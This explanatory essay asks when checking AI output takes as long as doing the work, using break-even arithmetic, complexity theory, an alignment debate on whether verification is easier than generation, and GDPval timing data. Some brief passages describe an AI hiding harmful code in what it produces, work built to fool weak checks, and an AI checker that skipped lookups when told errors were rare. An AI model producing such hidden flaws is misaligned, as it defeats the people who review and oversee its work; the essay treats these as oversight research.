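# Tasks where checking AI output costs as much as doing the work

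## What does it mean for checking to cost as much as doing the work?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a report, a computer program or a business plan in minutes. Some of what they write is wrong, and the errors usually read as well as the rest, so someone has to check the output before relying on it. Checking takes only a moment for some work, but for other work a proper check takes about as long as doing the job from scratch, and then it is unclear how much work the AI has saved.

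The effort needed to check AI output matters for forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. If people can catch mistakes with little effort, unreliable AI can already do much of the work. Otherwise, the AI has to be right nearly every time before anyone can rely on it for the task. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, puts the necessary success rate for some of these tasks at 98% or more.

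Suppose two jobs would each take a competent person ten hours, and one of them is making a school timetable. An AI system produces the timetable, and the deputy head checks that no teacher is in two rooms at once, every class has a room, and nobody teaches on a day off. With a spreadsheet, this takes perhaps fifteen minutes. If the timetable meets all these rules, it works, regardless of how the system produced it.

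The other job is a strategy memo on whether a furniture company should open shops in Poland. The AI's memo recommends it, with market figures, a page on competitors and a projected profit in the third year. The director who reads it can confirm in an hour that the sums add up and the links open. But the recommendation depends on choices she cannot see from the page, such as which competitors to count, what rent to assume and what to leave out. To learn whether those choices were sound, she has to gather the market data herself, build her own estimate and compare the results, which is more or less the work of writing the memo.

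The *draft* is the AI system's output before anyone has decided whether to use it. *Unaided time* is how long a competent person needs to do the task without AI, which is 600 minutes for both the timetable and the memo. *Checking* is the work a person does to decide whether the draft is good enough to use, and the *checking ratio* is checking time divided by unaided time. The timetable's ratio is 15/600, or 0.025. If the memo takes nine hours to check, its ratio is 0.9. The director spends those nine hours on *re-derivation*, which means checking the answer by working it out again from the sources or from first principles.

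*Ground truth* is the fact or outcome that settles whether an answer was right. The timetable's ground truth is available at once because it consists of the grid and the rules. But a written answer key can be wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on document work of the kind that regulated financial firms do. One answer key listed a client as meeting the legal size thresholds when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The study's automated safeguards all missed the error, and Ahuja caught it only because a result looked implausible.

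The memo has no answer key until the shops have traded for a few years. An *escaped error* is a mistake still present when somebody, here the director, accepts and uses the work. It is also a *latent error* if nothing looks wrong until a later event exposes it, such as the leases coming up for renewal at rents nobody had allowed for. The *feedback delay* is the time between accepting the work and learning whether it was right. It is separate from checking time, because waiting three years takes almost no labour, but it can also rule out a check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes both limits in its definition of a verifiable task: a human expert must be able to measure the ground truth of the output within an acceptable delay and at a cost below what the task is worth.

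### The break-even condition

Suppose a worker spends P minutes prompting the AI and waiting, then V minutes checking the draft. A share q of drafts fail the check, and for those the worker starts again and does the whole task by hand, in H minutes. On average, AI saves time only if

P + V + qH < H

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, estimates savings with nearly the same calculation, using recorded review times in place of V. Review took 109 minutes on average, for tasks that took 404 minutes.

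Suppose prompting and waiting take 20 minutes for the 600-minute memo, and one draft in five fails, which adds an average of 120 minutes. If an hour is enough to check the draft, the average total is 20 + 60 + 120 = 200 minutes, which saves the director 400. If the check takes nine hours, the average total is 20 + 540 + 120 = 680 minutes, 80 more than if she had written the memo herself.

Dividing the condition by H shows that the checking ratio, V/H, must be less than 1 − q − P/H. For the memo, this limit is about 0.77, or 460 minutes of checking. A better AI system raises the limit, but even with one that never fails (q = 0), a nine-hour check brings the total to 560 minutes. Flawless drafts would therefore save only 40 of the 600 minutes if the director still checked them in full. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the general rule that the speedup can never exceed unaided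 time divided by the time spent prompting, waiting and checking. For the memo, that maximum is 7.5 times with a one-hour check and 1.07 times with a nine-hour check.

People often don't redo a whole memo because of one bad paragraph, and in those cases qH overstates the time a failure adds. But the nine-hour check still wouldn't be worthwhile, since the total would be 560 minutes even if repairs took no time. The 20 minutes for P may well be too low. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical framework for how human effort grows with the size of a task, puts product strategy among the jobs where people must both specify the work in detail and verify it, because the AI cannot correct itself.

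Many people do neither of these things with a bad draft and prompt again instead. In *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), the programmer who blogs as Glyph analyzes this case, where the worker repeats the cycle of prompting, waiting and checking until a draft passes. If each attempt fails with the same chance q, the task takes (P + V)/(1 − q) on average, which is less than H under exactly the same condition as before. Prompting again changes only the size of the saving or loss. With the one-hour check, the memo takes 100 minutes instead of 200. With the nine-hour check, it takes 700 instead of 680. In Glyph's own example, a 45-minute task with eleven minutes per attempt, using the AI saves a minute if it takes four attempts on average and loses ten if it takes five.

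### When the check misses errors

The sums above hold only if the check catches every error, which real checks don't do. Lijo imagines two analysts who each have an AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand would take ninety minutes. One analyst reads the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The careless analyst is much faster, but the two wrong figures go on to whoever uses the brief next.

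In a more realistic calculation, the chance of catching an error depends on how long the worker looks. Lijo does this, as do Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a mathematical model of workers who decide how much to delegate and how hard to check. In both, more checking finds more errors, but each extra minute finds fewer than the last, and no amount of checking gives certainty. Huang and colleagues also assume that checking gets more demanding as it goes deeper, because early effort finds the obvious mistakes and later effort means recomputing results independently or calling in an expert.

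In the memo example, suppose that finding an error takes three hours of checking on average, a number invented for illustration. With the curve Lijo uses, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is then s = 1 − e^(−V/180). The average time becomes P + V + qsH, because the director redoes only the memos she knows to be wrong. A share q(1 − s) of all memos goes out with an error.

| Length of check | Average total if the check catches everything | Share of errors the check really catches | Average total with the real check | Wrong memos accepted |
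|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 200 minutes | 28% | 114 minutes | about 1 in 7 |
| 540 minutes | 680 minutes | 95% | 674 minutes | about 1 in 100 |

The one-hour check now looks even better than it did under the perfect-check formula, 114 minutes against 200, because it misses errors. When the director doesn't notice an error in a memo, she doesn't spend time rewriting it. Anyone who measures only time will see a large gain, and it will be largest for the people who check least.

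### Cheap checks, long checks and weak checks

**Checking is much faster than doing the work.** The timetable is one example, and so are Sudoku puzzles, which Jason Wei uses in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Factoring is the extreme case. Nobody can practically recover two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, but a computer can confirm a proposed answer in a split second. The consultant John D. Cook, who gives this example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable wherever verifying is far easier than generating. The break-even condition supports this even when the AI is usually wrong. With 20 minutes of prompting and a 15-minute check, an AI that gets nine timetables in ten wrong still leaves the deputy head slightly ahead, at 575 minutes on average. If she prompts again after each failure instead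 of making the timetable herself, and each attempt has the same one-in-ten chance of success, she finishes in 350 minutes on average.

**Checking can take as long as doing the work.** Wei's plainest example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means doing the addition again. He also mentions some data-processing programs, where understanding someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. Checking can also take longer than the work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Mochen Yang points out in *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) that the task doesn't have to be hard, and gives the examples of translating a paragraph and pulling one number from a particular table in each of a million PDFs. To check any one of those numbers, a person has to repeat the whole task of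 opening the PDF, finding the table and reading the figure.

The translation example is probably too strong, as a bilingual reader can usually compare two texts faster than she could write the second. The PDF example seems to conflict with Ahuja's view that checking fields extracted from documents takes much less work than extracting them, so AI is worth using even if a person reviews everything. Both can be right, depending on whether the checker knows where to look. If finding the table is most of the work, a checker who has to find it again saves nothing, while one who knows the page number saves nearly all of it. Ahuja adds that AI is not worth using for judgement-heavy tasks, where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. This follows from the break-even condition, but he measured what share of the output a person would have to review, and nobody timed the reviewers.

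**Some checks look easy but cannot detect the error that matters.** In another example from Ahuja, the task was to say whether an account's closing balance matched its opening balance plus a list of transactions and, if not, by how much it was off. Half the test cases contained a deliberate mismatch. One model got the yes-or-no part right about half the time and the amount right far less often. Anyone who tried it once and asked only whether the books balanced had a fair chance of seeing a correct answer and concluding that the tool worked.

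Some of the usual examples of work that is quick to check actually take about as much effort to check as to do. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can verify that the photos load, but can't tell by clicking around whether the site leaks passwords. MIT Sloan lists summarising text among the uses where people can check the output quickly and where companies have therefore adopted AI first. A reader can see in a minute that a summary reads well, but only someone who has read the original would notice that it omits the main objection.

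The director's hour with the memo is a weak check of this sort. Fifteen minutes with the timetable is enough to settle whether it works, but an hour with the memo doesn't settle whether the memo does. Recording a checking ratio of 0.1 for the memo would therefore wrongly group it with the timetable. The ratios of two tasks are comparable only when the checks catch about the same share of the errors that matter.

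HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) goes further and calls a superficial check meaningless, because a verifier must understand the work well enough to challenge it. That overstates things a little, since an hour's reading will catch a broken sum or a dead link, but it is right about the errors that would make the shops in Poland fail. People will probably also overrate their quick checks of AI work in particular. A reader can often judge a human colleague's competence from small signs, such as whether the colleague uses the trade's terms properly. Glyph points out that this habit fails with language models, which have absorbed the expert literature of every industry and sound like experts whether or not they are right. He advises going back to the primary sources every time, which for a memo like this one would take the nine hours.

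Sometimes a weak check is still the sensible choice. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, treats the cost of an error and the cost of validation as separate questions, and advises avoiding cases where both are high. If the memo is one of a dozen ideas for a brainstorming session, an hour of checking is enough. If the company is about to sign ten-year leases based on it, one wrong memo in seven is too many, and the director has to spend the nine hours checking it or write it herself.

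## Why is checking cheap for some tasks and expensive for others?

Most people expect checking an answer to be easier than finding it. Trying a password takes a second, while guessing one can take years. Some AI researchers rely on this difference to argue that people will be able to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Computer science supports this expectation for tasks like the school timetable, but much less so for tasks like the strategy memo.

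### Answers that come with a certificate

To check a completed Sudoku, a person confirms that the printed clues are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains every digit once. The completed grid is a *certificate* for the answer "yes, this puzzle has a solution". A certificate is extra information delivered with an answer that lets someone confirm the answer with far less work than finding it. In factoring, the certificate is the pair of primes, and the check is one multiplication.

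*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If it grows with the square, for example, doubling the problem's size quadruples the checking time. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

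Inference's *When existence is inefficient* uses logical formulas to illustrate the gap between checking an answer and finding one. Each variable in a formula is either true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. With 1,000 variables, checking one choice is quick. But there are 2^1000 choices, a number with 302 digits, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for finding one that works.

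Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If P equaled NP, finding a solution would never be much harder than verifying one, according to lecture notes from Harvard (2021).

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no algorithm finds quickly in every case. Aaronson notes in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that people could still ask whether randomized or quantum algorithms solve such problems quickly, or whether typical cases are easy even though the worst ones are not. Factoring might still have a fast algorithm, as primality testing turned out to. Researchers knew by the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime was in NP, and in 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021),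 three computer scientists in Kanpur found an algorithm that put it in P. A proof that P ≠ NP would also concern only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), bases an argument on this restriction in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people who think verifying is generally easier than generating took the idea from problems in NP. In his view, they can claim only that verifying is easier among problems that are easy to verify, which he considers much less impressive. He makes a similar point about ordinary work in the comments. Tasks that are easy to check are the easiest to outsource and therefore the most likely to be profitable, so people's experience of delegating comes mostly from those tasks.

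His counterexample is about whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can check for every possible program whether it halts. One commenter gives a similar example with prime numbers, in which someone multiplies two large primes and hands over only the product. The multiplication takes a moment, but the recipient has to factor the product to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

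*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) contrasts Wentworth's views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In the discussion of it, Wentworth gives examples from ordinary life, such as choosing the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He can't write a test for that because he doesn't understand his values well enough. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he wants.

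In another example, a contractor delivers a large chunk of code for an app, and the customer needs to know if it does the right thing and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can prove that a program meets a written specification. But Wentworth thinks writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would distrust the tool's assumptions anyway.

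He believes that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the water bottle, have faults he hasn't noticed that make his life worse and would be worth paying to fix. For example, a badly placed chair and screen can give someone a sore neck long before they connect the pain with the furniture. This is his impression, and he admits that testing it would take thorough research into many objects. A commenter who has looked into popular products reports mostly finding clever features that were easy to miss.

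### What the replies establish

Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, objects in the discussion of Wentworth's halting example that P and NP are classes of questions, and that each question allows many kinds of proof. For a fixed question, if the checker may choose any valid kind of proof, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore what the solver sent and run the solver's method again. This re-derivation limits the checking ratio to about 1. If P ≠ NP, there are also questions for which checking is feasible and solving isn't.

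She is right, but a checking ratio of 1 doesn't help the director. The limit also applies only if some method can settle the question. A second analyst could spend ten hours on the Polish shops and recommend the opposite, leaving the director with no proof that either memo was right.

Tasks that take longer to verify than to propose are consistent with this limit, because proposing an answer can take less work than solving the problem. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a new diet and an essay full of factual claims. It connects the essay with Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Finding a diet that really improves health, instead of just suggesting one, would take the same years of trials as checking it. An author who looked up every statement before writing it down would spend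 about as long as the fact-checker. AI drafts are often proposals in this sense, and the reader has to establish their claims.

Christiano thinks the halting example is mostly irrelevant to delegation, because customers can refuse work that is hard to check. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, he would send back any program that didn't obviously halt. Wentworth answers that this fails against someone who is looking for work that fools the customer, since a customer without doubts won't send the work back.

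The refrigerator raises a different difficulty. Another commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post points out that choosing the best one isn't even a problem in the mathematical sense. Counting how many choices of values make a formula true is probably hard to verify, but the task is fully defined, and a slow program could do it by trying every choice. Nobody can describe even a slow program for choosing the best refrigerator, because nobody has defined success, and more computing power wouldn't supply the definition. If somebody could write down a formula that scored each model correctly, the task would become easy, because a computer could score them all and pick the winner. Much of the memo also lacks a definition of success.

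Another reply there is that Wentworth argues against the claim that verification is easy, when his opponents only claim that it is easier than generation. Buyers may well overlook a refrigerator's faults, but building a better one would still be much harder than spotting them. That seems right, and it means a purchase can have a tiny checking ratio even when the check is weak.

Christiano's confidence comes from everyday cases. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replies that reviewing is only easier because reviewers don't have to find every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano responds that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching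 fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. They largely disagree about how many errors the check has to catch. Christiano's standard suits work that can tolerate an occasional miss, but work where a single miss could be disastrous calls for Wentworth's.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, collects more cases where checking is easier than doing in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones that they could never build. Employers spend much less time evaluating staff than the staff spend working, and he argues that promotions and firings would otherwise be essentially random. He also gives exceptions, such as nutritional supplements. Buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment whether the pills contain what the label claims, and poor products often flood the market. Judging whether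 a signature is genuine is also harder than writing one.

Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take 12 hours in total, a ratio of about 0.012. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct, because both committees can miss the same mistake. Wentworth gives the example of a biology paper in which a reader can look for badly faked data, but he says the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to tell reliably whether its main result is right.

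Leike's argument is stronger for bugs. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) says he finds it much easier to confirm a bug in a large program when someone points it out than to find it himself. The person reporting it can name an input that triggers the fault and the line where the program goes wrong, so the checker only has to look there. Christiano says the same about security holes. He looked at some results from a contest for writing malicious code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. He says he hasn't seen an attack that is still hard to recognize after it has been pointed out. Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such attacks if they existed. Either way, confirming reported bugs doesn't show that none are left, and Leike acknowledges that an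 AI assistant might not find them all.

### Five properties that decide the cost

The disagreement gets smaller when the question is about a particular task. Five properties explain most of the difference in how much work it takes to check the timetable, the contractor's code and the memo.

| Property | School timetable | Contractor's code, checked for security | Strategy memo |
|---|---|---|---|
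| Does the answer come with a certificate? | Yes, the grid itself | Usually not | No |
| Has anyone written down the goal? | Yes, as a list of rules | In part | Only in broad terms |
| Can people check the parts separately? | Yes, teacher by teacher and room by room | In part, but holes can arise where parts meet | The sums, but not the judgement |
| What does the answer claim? | A workable timetable exists | No security hole exists | Among other things, that nothing important is missing |
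| Does ground truth exist yet? | Yes | An attack can reveal a hole, but never prove there are none | Not until the shops have traded |

Checking is easier when the output comes with a certificate that the checker can process. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, suggests having an AI supply a formal proof with its result. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every logical step, then rejects the proof if it is wrong. A proof written for human readers may not help. *How to check a proof* (2017) describes the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof, which a workshop at Oxford in December 2015 made no definite progress on verifying. It also quotes a news report that nobody wanted to spend years understanding the argument only to learn that it wasn't a proof.

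People can sometimes make checking quick by doing the slow work in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Both take effort to prepare, but people can then use them to check thousands of answers. A check prepared for a memo that one company needs once can't be reused in this way. Preparation may also help with only some answers. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones quickly confirms some names, but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

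**A written goal makes a mechanical check possible**, but the check is only as good as the goal. Cook looked into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone program. The formally verified software was guaranteed to work if, for example, two objects flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do. Cook thinks trying to prove the wrong thing is a far more likely problem than a fault in the proof assistant. So part of the work of checking can move into writing the specification, and a person still has to judge whether the specification matches what users need.

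Checking is easier when people can check the parts separately. A Sudoku checker can finish one row and forget about it before starting the next, and ten checkers could share the work. Many tasks don't divide like this. One commenter gives the example of a medical test. It's trivial to design one with no false positives, by never reporting the disease, or one with no false negatives, by always reporting it. Designing a test that does well on both is much harder, so people learn little about a test's quality by checking only one.

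The size of the part being checked also matters. A programmer in the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post describes being lost when a colleague implements the next step of a half-finished program, because the step belongs to a plan that the colleague would have carried out differently. Finished code is much faster to review than to build. But whether it was the right feature depends on the plan for the whole project, and whether the project was right depends on where the company should be going. The code review is fast because it leaves out those larger questions, whereas the memo is about one of them.

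**A claim that something exists is often easier to check than a claim that nothing of the kind does.** One working example proves the first, but proving the second means ruling out every possibility, either one by one or with a general argument. For a formula with 1,000 true-or-false variables, a single choice of values can show that the formula can be true, but there may be no short way to show that all 2^1000 choices fail. Computer scientists have a separate class, *co-NP*, for questions in which every "no" has a certificate that is quick to check. "Is this program secure?" is loosely of this kind, since one demonstrated attack proves that it isn't. So is "Does this research summary include every relevant study?", since one missing study proves that it doesn't, but a reader who wants to confirm that it does has to search the literature again.

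Some claims of absence do have certificates. A prime number has no divisors other than 1 and itself, but primality is in NP, so a checker with the right certificate doesn't have to try every possible divisor. People can also design the work so that the absence is easy to see. For example, a program with no loops and no calls to itself can't run forever. Many websites let users write only in a simple format such as Markdown, as one commenter notes, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary web code is harmless. Such restrictions take away some of the producer's freedom, and it's not obvious how to restrict a strategy memo so that an overlooked competitor would be just as easy to see.

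**Whether ground truth exists yet.** The diet's effects and the shops' profits lie in the future, so reading can't settle them today. Waiting doesn't always help, either. In another example from Wentworth, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, a worker still doesn't know whether their own part was good. If each worker had a 99% chance of getting their part right, the product would fail about 63% of the time, and finding the faulty part could be a large project.

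In other cases the ground truth exists but is too dangerous to obtain. The quickest way to test a program is normally to run it. Leike considers code in which an AI system might have hidden something harmful. Running that code could cause the harm, so a reviewer would have to find the flaw by reading alone. Leike thinks it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch.

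## How long do experts take to check AI work?

Patwardhan and colleagues timed both the work and the check for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The work took 404 minutes on average and the check took 109, which gives a checking ratio of 0.27. Checking would rarely be a serious obstacle if that ratio held for most office work, but experts spent the 109 minutes grading a draft, and a draft can get a good grade and still be unsafe to use.

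### How GDPval estimates the saving

The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark, gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples. Other experts from the same occupation each received the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled versions of the finished work, which they ranked.

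The 404-minute figure comes from the task writers' estimates, which other professionals reviewed. The 109-minute figure comes from software that timed the graders, counting only the first time each grader graded a task.

From these times, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average total P + V + qH, as in the break-even condition. V is 109 minutes and H is 404. P counts the model's running time but not the time a person spends writing the prompt, and q is the share of drafts that graders didn't prefer to the human version. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, took about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its draft 39% of the time. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If she keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, she needs (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times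 as fast as without AI.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed by model time alone | Speed with one try, then redoing by hand | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but the only one that increased the expert's total time. Each review takes 27% as long as the task, so a model has to succeed on slightly more than 27% of tasks to save time, and o4-mini only just does. OpenAI's announcement, as Lijo quotes it, said frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

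Redoing failed drafts takes up most of GPT-5's 360 minutes, and the formula assumes that every failure means starting again. In an unreviewed preprint, Lijo, an independent researcher, replaces this assumption with a range. The speedup is 1.12 if every failed draft needs a complete redo, and 404/(4.5 + 109), or 3.56, if fixing a failed draft takes no time. Readers can check both figures by repeating the divisions with OpenAI's published averages. The upper figure is the ceiling from his general rule, so better drafts can't raise it.

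For GPT-5, the true figure is probably well inside Lijo's range. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate its losing drafts. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but weaker than the human version, and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid that share of the losing drafts and used the rest, she would redo about 18% of all drafts and work about 2.2 times as fast.

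### If the review took as long as the work

For a task like the strategy memo, where a proper check takes about as long as the job, the checking time V would be around 404 minutes. The total time with GPT-5 would then be 4.5 + 404 + 246, or about 655 minutes, so the expert would work 0.62 times as fast as without AI. Even if she never rejected a draft, she would spend 408.5 minutes on a task that takes her 404 minutes without AI.

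Newer models win far more often. On a poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the top model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These results don't include new review times, so the table below combines GPT-5.5's success rate, counting ties as successes, with the old review time and GPT-5's running time.

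| Review time | GPT-5 (39% accepted) | GPT-5.5 (84.9% accepted) | No draft ever rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 minutes (ratio 0.27) | 1.12× | 2.32× | 3.56× |
| 202 minutes (ratio 0.5) | 0.89× | 1.51× | 1.96× |
| 404 minutes (ratio 1) | 0.62× | 0.86× | 0.99× |

With a 109-minute review, the newer model roughly doubles the expert's speed. When checking takes as long as the work, using the newer model still loses time, but less than using the older one. The highest checking ratio at which AI saves time rises from about 0.38 to 0.84. That is a big change for many kinds of work, but the memo's ratio was 0.9, which is still too high for AI to save time.

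The 109 minutes may also be too short for newer drafts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave AI models multi-week projects built from thousands of files, such as emails, Slack threads and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A grader can spot an unusable file in seconds but has to go back through the sources to notice that such a detail is missing.

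GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up to GDPval, has longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, but gives no checking times.

### What the 109 minutes measures

GDPval's graders had to pick the better of two versions, which can take much less work than deciding whether either is right. They could also compare the AI's version with a professional's to see where one of them might be wrong, whereas the furniture company's director has only the draft.

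Even on this easier question, graders often disagreed. Two experts who graded the same draft agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called it a tie. If each had picked the AI's version at random 39% of the time, they would have agreed about 52% of the time. Part of the disagreement is probably taste, since graders also considered style and layout, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. But when other experts re-rated GPT-5's losing drafts, 23% of the ratings favoured the AI's version. The formula treats every grader's verdict as correct, and Lijo points out that GDPval doesn't measure the errors left in accepted drafts.

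The 109-minute figure could overstate checking time because it covers the first time a grader saw a task. It therefore includes reading the request and the source files, some of which a person who had set the task would already know. The formula also leaves out the time somebody would normally spend reviewing the human's work. If every human version got a 109-minute review too, GPT-5's speedup with one try would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

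**The unaided time is even less certain.** The task writers estimated it themselves, and a summary table in the same paper gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for these 220 tasks, instead of 404 minutes. With 569 minutes, the checking ratio falls to 0.19 and GPT-5's speedup with one try rises to 1.24. The same table gives a median of 5 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, gives a median of 2.34 hours for the same tasks. With a 109-minute review, a task that short has a checking ratio of 0.78, and trying GPT-5 once would slow the expert down to about 0.7 times her normal speed. This probably understates her speed, since shorter tasks should be quicker to review, but it shows how much the result depends on the estimate of unaided time.

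The average also doesn't show how the tasks differed. They ranged from half an hour to 100 hours, but even if they had all been equally long, a ratio of 0.27 could mean either that every task was fairly quick to check, or that four in five had a ratio of 0.09 and the rest took as long to check as to do. AI would save time on every task in the first case, but lose time on a fifth of them in the second.

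Tasks with high ratios may also be rarer in GDPval than in ordinary work. The benchmark leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and graders rated 89% of its requests as well specified. Someone choosing a shop location in Poland would probably rely on local knowledge and conversations with property agents, which wouldn't be in any source file.

Finally, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, the formula doesn't account for the harm from catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing drafts were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That comes to just under 2% of all drafts. If reviewers missed one in four of these, a rate invented for illustration, one catastrophic draft would get through in about every 220 tasks. With one try per task, GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per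 task, or roughly 160 hours over 220 tasks, but the harm from a single wrong diagnosis could easily outweigh that saving.

### Experts and AI systems that checked real drafts

The GDPval formula describes a hypothetical expert, but Zeinali and colleagues report times for real experts who used AI on the same 220 tasks. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window, and their recorded time includes prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. On average, they took about 23% less time than experts without AI, or worked about 1.3 times as fast. The 95% interval runs from 46% less time to 5% more.

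The 23% figure is less reliable than it looks. It appears to come from a breakdown that counts only tasks where a separate AI system, working alone, matched the assisted expert's result. On tasks where that system matched the *unaided* expert, the saving calculated from the paper's figures is nearly half, with time valued at each occupation's wage. Different people also did the assisted and unaided versions, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the assistance.

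The assisted experts' work also seems to have been better. The AI system working alone matched their results only about half as often as it matched those of the unaided experts, although another AI model judged these comparisons. For tasks like GDPval's, then, there is reasonable evidence that people can benefit from using AI even when they have to check its work.

Zeinali and colleagues don't report checking time separately. But if the assisted experts took 77% of the unaided time in total, including checking, the average checking ratio was at most 0.77. Checking presumably took much less time than that, and nobody tested how many errors the experts missed.

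Lijo timed both doing the work and checking it, with an AI as the checker instead of a person. The task was to write a brief with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrote the draft, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked it and could look up each figure in the filings. Drafting and checking together took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and cost 2.2 times as much. Sonnet looked up every figure in all 20 drafts and corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors.

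In another part of the experiment, Lijo planted one wrong figure in each draft and limited how many lookups Sonnet could make. Sonnet caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with the full nine.

Sonnet also checked less when Lijo told it that errors were rare. In a test where 30% of the drafts contained an error, he told it the rate was 3%. It then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. When he gave it the true rate, no errors got through. Lijo had written the costs of lookups and errors into Sonnet's instructions, and he notes that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. Still, it suggests that the length of a check depends on the checker's expectations as well as on the task.

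### What workers say about their own checking

Use.AI, an AI vendor, surveyed 8,316 adults in the UK, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia and Latin America who use AI at work. TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* reports that 39% of them said checking the AI's work took longer than making their own version.

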